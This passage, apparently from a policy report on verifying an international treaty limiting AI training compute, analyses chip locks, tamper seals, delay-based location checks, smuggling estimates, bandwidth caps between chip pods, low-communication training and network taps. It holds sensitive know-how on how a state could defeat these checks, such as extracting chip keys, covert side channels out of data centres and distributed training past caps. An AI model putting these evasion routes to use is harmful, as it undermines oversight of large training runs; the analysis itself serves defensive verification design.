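| Another 100,000 chips | $1.3 billion | $10 million |
| Time for 100,000 chips | About 4 years | The time to discover it, then perhaps weeks |

On these assumptions, the reusable break becomes cheaper at about 15,500 chips. It also works on any later chips of the same design, so a state with a large stock has a strong reason to look for one.

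At $10,000 per chip, even attacking the chips individually would cost less than half their $3 billion price, and the four-year delay would probably deter a state more than the expense. Ansari's claim that individual attacks are economically implausible looks much stronger if each chip takes $100,000 of work, because the total would then exceed $10 billion.

Petrie implies a similar standard. If the billion-dollar project he wants to stop is to unlock fewer than 10,000 chips, unlocking each chip must cost more than $100,000.

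A low cap is much harder to protect. A hundred H100s would be enough to break the cap in the MIRI draft, and on the assumptions above, a state could unlock that many in a day for $1.3 million. Even at $100,000 per chip, it would pay only about $10 million. Individual keys would therefore protect a cap far better if breaking it took 100,000 chips.

### Seals and random inspections

Tamper evidence works only if somebody looks for it, so inspectors would examine a random sample of the enclosures around the chips or servers.

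Inspectors can use a fairly small sample if the state has tampered with many chips. Suppose it has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips. Inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with only 100, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Both calculations assume that inspectors always recognise tampering and that the state can't swap out the suspect chips before the inspectors arrive.

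The seals might also be easier to defeat than they look. Petrie and Aarne mention that attackers can apparently break seals used in the Cold War, and suggest layering several kinds of protection so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one. A software attack like the one on Milan could leave the enclosure untouched, so Baker and colleagues require secure boot to reveal digital tampering as well as physical tampering.

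O'Gara and colleagues warn that if the enclosures also respond to intrusions, as in the FlexHEG design, even rare false alarms could cause trouble in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century, the cluster would have 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million of hardware a year. Frequent false alarms would also give a cheating state an excuse for a broken seal.

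Enclosures have to leave room for cooling, and they make ordinary maintenance harder by keeping out the owner's technicians. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not yet extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips.

### Short licences and planned replacement

Short licences can limit how long a known firmware flaw remains useful, because each renewal can require the latest firmware. But once an attacker can bypass the licence check, the length of the licence no longer matters.

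Treaty negotiators could also assume that every lock will eventually fail, and require owners to retire each chip design on a fixed schedule. Replacing 4 million H100s over five years would cost $24 billion a year at the price Baker and colleagues use, although owners would have replaced some of them anyway. Each new design could fix old flaws and force attackers to repeat at least part of their research.

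Five years may be too long, because researchers broke the Xeon 6's protection in little more than a year. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the old chips had been destroyed. Otherwise, a state that had secretly unlocked its old chips would keep them and receive new ones.

The schedule would be cheaper if the lock were in a separate part, such as a network card or an enclosure, because the AI chip could stay in use. Baker and colleagues favour separate verification devices partly because suppliers can design them for security and fit them to existing chips.

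### Designing for a state attacker

The usual standard for tamper protection is FIPS 140, a US certification for devices that store cryptographic keys. In mid-2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest physical rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers disclose little about how the devices work, and it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

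One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues was more pessimistic, saying that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a dedicated device for protecting keys) they had got hold of. Both accounts could be true if few outside researchers have been able to test those four devices.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues found no standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips.

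Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", which would put an entire AI processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure to prevent theft of AI models. They expect this to be substantially harder to build than existing security modules, which contain relatively simple circuits. They cite estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production.

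This estimate may be optimistic for a treaty. An AI company that buys a secure weight module wants it to work and will help guard it, whereas the owner of a treaty-locked chip may be the attacker. CNAS also gave a range of 18 months to four years for on-chip mechanisms in January 2024, so the newer figure may repeat the older one. If it does, the goal is no closer than it was more than two years ago.

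If serious work had begun in July 2026, the technology would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030 on that estimate. Ansari allows another four years for new chips to spread, which moves the date to between early 2032 and mid-2034.

Attackers' tools will improve while a chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper. Smaller features and more layers make it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit, but also for an inspector to find a hidden change. Baker and colleagues expect AI to help designers prove that their security software and circuits are correct, but it could presumably also help attackers find the mistakes that remain. A chip installed in 2032 might have to resist the tools of 2042, which its designers could not test it against.

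## Can chips be kept where they are meant to be?

Weak locks on AI chips would matter much less if inspectors could be sure that every chip stayed in a building they were watching. The longest real test of keeping such chips inside a boundary is the US attempt to keep them out of China, which began in October 2022. For most of that time, officials had no technical way to locate an exported chip, so they relied on licences, company records and investigations.

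The boundary itself kept moving. As Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, and it lifted that restriction in July. Then in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for some exports to China with a case-by-case review. (The bureau, known as BIS, runs export controls for the department.)

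### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI estimated the flow both where chips leave the legal supply chain and where they reach users in China.

On the export side, it listed the publicly alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The assumed detection rate ranges from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, and is based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

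To make an estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Based on journalists' reports, it assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that bypass the dealers, which brought the median estimate to about 700,000.

The two medians are close enough that the general scale is believable, but the detection rate is still a guess. Two cases account for about 90% of the export-end total, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI published its estimate.

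The larger case involves Supermicro, a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Asianet Newsable reported that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company that couldn't have stored or used it all, and brokers sent most of the servers on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The charges came about ten months later, which is long enough for a large training run.

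The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, though it acknowledges that they might all have stayed out of China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

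Some smaller cases are better documented. A plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s handled by the company Hao Global reached China. In November 2025, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals over chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia.

The profits from smuggling are large. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 abroad, but one reportedly sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A smuggler could spend $1 million moving that rack and still make $1.2 million.

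### Measuring distance by delay

The obvious way to track a chip would be GPS, but satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. The check has four steps:

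1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so a chip that replies after T milliseconds is at most 100 × T kilometres away, or 100 kilometres for a 1-millisecond reply. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious Verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the 1-millisecond limit to 150 kilometres.

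An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server. A slow reply proves very little about where the chip is. The check still suits export controls, because officials only need to know that the chip isn't in China. For example, a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, and no part of mainland China is that close.

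A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a chip in Gdansk would have to respond to a local server in well under a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. IAPS suspects that, with the strict speed-of-light limit, chips that are where they are meant to be might fail the check more than half the time.

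The Verifier could allow for normal internet delays, but an owner with a private fibre line might then reply faster than expected and make a chip appear closer than it was. More landmark servers would reduce the problem without loosening the limit. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen servers, at a total cost of under $1 million over several years.

Network congestion also causes false alarms, as *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out. The server can reduce these by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since delays vary between attempts and one fast reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby.

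### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't reply to the landmark server if it is in a crate, on a ship, awaiting repair or running in a military data centre with no outside connection. The server can't distinguish these chips from a smuggled one whose new owner has blocked the messages.

IAPS treats a chip's failure to respond as a warning sign, so somebody has to investigate it. If 2% of a million exported chips were in storage or under repair at any time, officials would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to explain, and a shipment the size of Hao Global's would make up less than a tenth of them. A central register of owners would help, because officials could ask each owner to switch on the missing chips or show them to an inspector.

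Even a good reply shows only where the chip was at that moment. If the server sends a challenge once a month, a chip could be moved the day after one test and used elsewhere for weeks before it misses the next. Physical inspections have the same weakness. One $120 million chip order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI's list still records the chips as smuggled.

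A stolen key is worse because another computer can use it to give a convincing reply. Once an owner has extracted a chip's key, as researchers have done with some server processors, an ordinary computer beside the landmark can answer for the chip while the chip works in another country. One computer could presumably answer for thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key theft the main security problem.

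In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A treaty would also need evidence that a chip's owner couldn't imitate a fingerprint.

### What US law and Nvidia now require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defence bill.

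Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, and it has passed a version of it every year for half a century.

Nvidia acted first, announcing on 30 November that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, and BIS can use the results in audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each chip counts as two H100s, that is less than 1% of the world's stock of AI computing power. Nvidia has not announced penalties for neoclouds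 that fail to comply, and in early November it did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that location tracking would be unworkable at scale, easy to fool and a target for hackers. Hoefer expected honest companies to pay for the system and deal with its false alarms while smugglers found ways around it. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

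Supporters reply that the system only has to show investigators where to look, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues. A check of that kind might have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's much sooner. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which backs the bill, adds that the bill's text cannot be read to require kill switches or chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

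The supporters are more convincing on feasibility. Nvidia now runs a system that it and its allies had doubted, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Hoefer warns that a smuggler could send the messages through a proxy server. That applies to simpler tracking methods, but with a delay-based check the detour only makes the chip look further away. He is right that honest companies would have to account for chips that don't respond, although the servers used for the checks would be cheap.

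Hoefer also objected that a chip's location means little without context. The user of a chip in Singapore might be an American company or a middleman with ties to China.

### Renting a chip abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in Malaysia. The chip stays where its owner said it would be, so it passes every location check.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they made up a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, Chinese companies were renting nearly twice as much computing as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, according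 to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Much of this appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains its October 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing than about 760 H100s provide. Linked data centres count together. A data centre also needs permission if it starts renting to such customers after the chips arrive. If it won't say who its customers are, the exporter has to treat the refusal as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets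 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule depends on customer records, which front companies can falsify. It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS authority over all of it, and a bill that would grant that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

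The records don't show what chips are used for, which BIS would have to know to apply an exception for systems that only recommend content or products. The operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting takes place, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks it is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The chips' location and the customer's name would not show whether the chips were being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

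The 760-chip threshold, which WilmerHale calls notably low, is high compared with the strictest treaty proposal, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, 760 H100s would reach that cap in about 15 days.

### From export controls to a treaty

The smuggling figures come from a period when hardly anyone was checking chips remotely, since Nvidia's tracking software dates only from late 2025. They show how many chips smugglers can get past licences and investigations when profits are high. Because no smuggler in the known cases had to defeat a delay-based check, the figures don't measure how well such checks would work.

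A treaty could remove some of the causes of smuggling. Selling smuggled AI chips is legal in China, which makes the smuggling harder for American investigators to stop. If China had agreed to a limit, its police could shut down those sales. But if the Chinese government were breaking the agreement, it could protect the smugglers and use its laboratories to extract keys from the chips.

Location checks would also have to be more precise for a treaty than for export controls. Export officials want to know that a chip is outside China, whereas treaty inspectors would need to know that it was still in a particular building, perhaps in China. IAPS reports that the best methods have a typical error of just under 10 kilometres when there are plenty of landmarks nearby, which is too large to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse on the next street.

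A landmark server inside the data centre would help, but to confirm that a chip was within a kilometre, it would need to receive the chip's reply in about a hundredth of a millisecond, including the time the chip took to sign it. Inspectors would also have to stop the state from moving the server. China might also object to the software. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* notes that China has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chips.

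Inspectors who can enter the building can count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, whereas remote checks would probably need chips with better security first. Remote checks would be most useful for monitoring sites that inspectors rarely visit, and for prompting a visit when chips stop responding.

Export controls can also succeed while losing some chips, because their purpose is to slow China down. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional 10% of China's rented computing that the new rule stops would put China's most advanced computing a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. A treaty with a low cap could tolerate far less leakage. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a treaty kept track of 99.9% of them, 22,000 would be untracked. Someone who gathered those in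 one place could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours and 10²⁷ in almost a year and a half.

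## Can limits on the connections between chips prevent large training runs?

A large training run moves far more data between chips than most other AI work does. Inspectors could therefore use the connections between chips to help detect such a run, which they can't do just by confirming that the chips are in a declared building. A treaty could cap the speed of these connections or let inspectors record the data that passes through them. Neither method depends on security features inside the chips.

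### Why training produces so much traffic

A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work among many chips. In the most common method, data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different training examples. At each step, every group calculates a gradient, which lists how much to change each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The groups then average their gradients and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

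Scher and Thiergart estimate the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s.

- The gradient has one number for each parameter. At 2 bytes each, that is about 810 gigabytes.
- Each training step takes about 6.2 seconds.
- Each group therefore has to send about 131 gigabytes a second, and receive the same amount.

When the same chips answer users' questions, only text has to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s could read about 40,000 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training requires.

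### Fast groups with slow links between them

RAND's researchers proposed a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Scher and Thiergart proposed changing the networking equipment to get a similar effect with existing chips. Each "pod" of 128 H100s would keep its internal connections of 400 gigabits a second, but its connection to anything outside the pod would be limited to 1 megabit a second (Mb/s).

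The 1 Mb/s cap was chosen on the assumption that a cheater could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, cutting traffic from 131 gigabytes a second to about 13 megabytes a second. A 1 Mb/s link carries only 125 kilobytes a second, which is barely enough for text, so even then training across pods would be about 100 times slower than normal.

A cheater might instead put different layers of one model in different pods (pipeline parallelism). The pods would then exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. This requires sending less data, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mb/s link would allow only 12.5 tokens a second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

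The cap would also inconvenience honest users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

A more basic problem is that a pod can train a model without any outside connection. At the rate used earlier, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest cap in the treaty proposals, in about three months. They would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ and 250 years to reach 10²⁷. Slow links could therefore help enforce a high cap, but a low cap would require much smaller pods. Smaller pods would be less efficient for legitimate work. For example, a pod of eight H100s can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at its usual precision.

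Bandwidth caps also do little to stop a developer from running a model to produce training data for another model. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could become the part of training that uses the most computing. If it did, most of the forbidden computing could take place inside pods without exceeding the cap.

### Training with less communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method for groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Doing this every 100 steps instead of after every step reduces communication by a factor of about 100. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies become more different between exchanges, and that the final model gets worse as the gaps get longer.

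A model trained on separate groups of chips with low-bandwidth connections between them can perform almost as well as one trained the standard way. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model in eight groups, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training. The model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for a model trained the standard way. The groups can use different generations of chips, and they don't wait for each other, so training continues when one fails. An inspector who shut down one group in a secret run might therefore slow the run without stopping it.

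That experiment took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the threshold of any proposed ban on training. Volunteers trained a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that this training run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the lowest proposed cap, and that the model matched the quality of Meta's older Llama 2 70B. Its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

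Rahman calls this the largest published run based on DiLoCo. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further these methods could go. The table shows the cheapest way to do the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training within about two years at sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each.

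| Connection speed at each site | Number of sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster that could do the same work. Compared with ordinary training, only about 37% of the calculations are useful. Most of the loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that were trained on different data, while compression loses only about 1%. The model is also smaller than it should be for that much training, because it has to fit in one site's memory. An efficient single cluster could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

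These figures are uncertain because the simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Slow connections still seem to be a serious obstacle, since cutting the speed from 100 to 10 Mb/s in the simulator multiplies the cost by about 90. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, because nobody could police every broadband connection. Inspectors at a declared data centre would have far fewer cables to check.

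Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", citing a DiLoCo result that cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold. This is a good objection to caps set at ordinary network speeds, but Scher and Thiergart's cap already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in required bandwidth.

With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, a pod training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 12 hours to send one update at 1 Mb/s, long enough to complete about 7,000 training steps. A smaller model wouldn't reduce that number much, because the pod would send each update faster but also finish each step sooner. The longest gap between updates in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart review is 500 steps, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model did worse with 500 than with 125. Waiting for the fast connection every 48 hours would lengthen the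 gap to about 28,000 steps.

Cheaters would therefore need roughly another 14-fold improvement before the cap stopped slowing them down. The Verifier could respond by tightening the cap. Scher and Thiergart think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, compared with the 17 bits in their estimate, so the cap could fall more than tenfold without affecting honest text services. After that, the Verifier would have little room to tighten it further.

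### Recording what passes between chips

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable or switch. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, taps would record random samples of all the data going in and out of the AI chips, including model data and kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. Sampling would be necessary because a single server's traffic, at around 100 gigabytes a second, would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

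The Verifier would then compare the samples with the code that the owner had declared:

1. Trusted chips rerun some of the kernels to confirm that the instructions do what they appear to do.
2. The Verifier works out what traffic the declared code should produce and checks that the samples match it. Alternatively, it tries to reconstruct the code from the samples.
3. As an extra check, the tap fills most of the chips' memory with random data and asks for it back. If the data comes back intact, there was little room to hide another model.

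Nobody has solved the second step. Some mismatches would be obvious, such as a pod that was supposedly answering questions but sent out several gigabytes of numbers every 12 hours. It would be much harder to show that the traffic came only from the declared code, especially if the owner designed that code to mislead.

Encryption could make the samples useless. Nvidia's confidential computing, which some on-chip checks would rely on, can encrypt data as it moves between chips. For the samples to be readable, the owner would have to share the keys with trusted analysis chips on its own premises, or turn confidential computing off for most work. Baker and colleagues suggest turning it on for occasional tests of a small part of the hardware, so that a treaty could use both the on-chip checks and the samples.

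The best places to put a tap are the connection between a chip and the memory packaged with it, and NVLink, Nvidia's own technology for linking its chips at around a terabyte a second. These are also the hardest places to tap, because doing so would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system. Taps between servers or racks are much easier to build, but they miss whatever happens inside each server or rack.

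Taps outside the rack can now miss a large amount of computing. One of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks connects 72 chips through NVLink and has the computing power of about 164 H100s. By the same arithmetic as before, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 71 days without sending any data past such a tap. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for the rack's working time by other means, such as power sensors and re-execution. Baker and colleagues similarly expect taps outside the rack to work best as a supplement to re-execution.

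The owner might distrust a rival's taps as much as a rival's guarantee processor. Besides open designs, Baker and colleagues recommend physical limits on what the taps can send out.

### Sealing the data centre

A bandwidth cap or a tap is useless if the owner can send data another way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers ways a state might do this, including hiding transmitters inside its servers. Several such routes could carry more than the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart would allow.

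| Route | Speed demonstrated or estimated | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 0.3 Mb/s at close range; 0.1 Mb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 0.8 Mb/s over 0.7 metres | Metal sheets and inspections |
| Ultrasound through steel | 17 Mb/s through about 6 cm | Air gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Signals in power cables | Several Mb/s | Filters and added noise |
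| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second | Letting the water fall through air into a grounded tank |

MIRI doesn't try to stop every leak. It aims to keep the total down to a few kilobits a second, which is much cheaper. The reasoning depends on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of available frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. An enclosure weakens the signal, and a jammer adds noise. To limit a channel with a billion hertz of available frequencies to 1 kilobit per second, the signal power must be less than a millionth of the noise power.

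A state could use a more powerful transmitter, but a stronger signal would be easier to detect. The Verifier knows the pattern of its own jamming, so it can subtract that noise and listen for any remaining signal. It can also briefly switch off the jammer without warning.

MIRI says that moving a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits a second. The model contains 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits, so the transfer would take 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief who could retrain the model afterwards might be able to compress it to about one bit per parameter, which would reduce the time to a little over five months.

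Training through a leak of 5 kilobits a second looks impractical, because a single update to a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to send, even with Covenant-72B's compression. But the same leak could carry about 25 million tokens of text a day, at 17 bits per token, so a state could still get a lot of secret work out of a model that was already on the chips. MIRI suggests wiping the chips' memory periodically, which would force the state to smuggle the model in again each time.

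MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight Nvidia racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, not counting guards and inspections. Inspectors would also need to take some racks apart to look for hidden devices. If this destroyed ten racks at $4 million each, it would cost $40 million. Searching the staff would be as important as any of the electronics, since someone could carry the whole 70-gigabyte model out on a memory stick.

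The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI also considers only covert evasion, by a state that must avoid being caught even once. Under that assumption, the Verifier can add layers of detection until cheating is too risky.

### How long would these limits last?

External devices can work with chips from any manufacturer, and replacing the devices costs far less than replacing the chips. By MIRI's figures, new sealing equipment for 100,000 chips in Nvidia's current racks would cost between $6 million and $26 million, while the racks would cost more than $5 billion.

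A treaty could also tighten an external cap as training methods improved, whereas a limit built into a chip would probably be much harder to change. But the owner can undo an external cap just as easily. Scher and Thiergart say a limit meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment.

Faster chips would gradually weaken the limits even without tampering. A sealed group of eight GB200 racks could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days and 10²⁵ in three months, so the groups would have to get smaller as chips improved. Faster chips would also need more bandwidth for legitimate use. If each of the 576 chips in such a group handled 5,000 tokens a second, the text alone would take about 50 Mb/s without better compression. MIRI allows for several gigabits a second.

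All of this applies only at sites the Verifier can enter. Low-communication training makes undeclared clusters more useful, because several small ones can work together over ordinary internet connections. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that the computing and network traffic at each site could then look the same as ordinary non-AI work.

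## Can outside measurements show what known chips are doing?

A network tap outside a rack misses activity among the chips inside it, so the Verifier needs another way to account for the chips' time. In several proposals, the Prover declares every job its chips run, and the Verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of those jobs to check that the declarations are true (re-execution). The Verifier then uses power meters or timing tests to check that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done (compute accounting).

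Neither re-execution nor power metering is enough alone. Re-execution can confirm a declared job, but the Prover could have run a secret one on the same chips an hour later. A power meter can show that the chips were busy but not that they ran the declared work, so the analysis in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume they did.

### Records that the Prover can't change later

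The approach comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that design, a chip's firmware copies the model parameters in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and stores a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

The developer separately keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model received them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full model saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed parameters.

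Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips. For a state with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run that reached twice the limit within 30 days of the run's end. With a limit of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-3 took to train, 24,300 inspections a year would be needed, because a smaller run uses fewer chips.

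This design still relies on the chip's own firmware to make honest copies, so it shares the weaknesses of other on-chip checks.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that moves the record-keeping outside the chips. Network taps calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure on-site computer. The Prover fails the check if it has deleted the data or altered it, because altered data won't match the hash.

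### Repeating part of the job

For training, the Verifier would use a method called proof-of-learning:

1. It picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
2. It loads the earlier one and repeats the training steps between them, using the declared data and settings.
3. It measures how far the resulting parameters are from the later checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance.

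The Prover won't want to give a rival its model and data, so this has to happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers cut off from outside networks. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier supply, guard and operate the chips, while the Prover controls the building around them and limits what information leaves.

Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree to trust the same complex chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes using at least three clusters, with one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one from a third party, and letting results leave the building only once the clusters agree.

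Each side could still use fast commercial AI chips for the repeated work. A simple trusted computer would give the AI chip the inputs but withhold the declared answer, so a compromised chip couldn't copy it.

### How many checks are enough?

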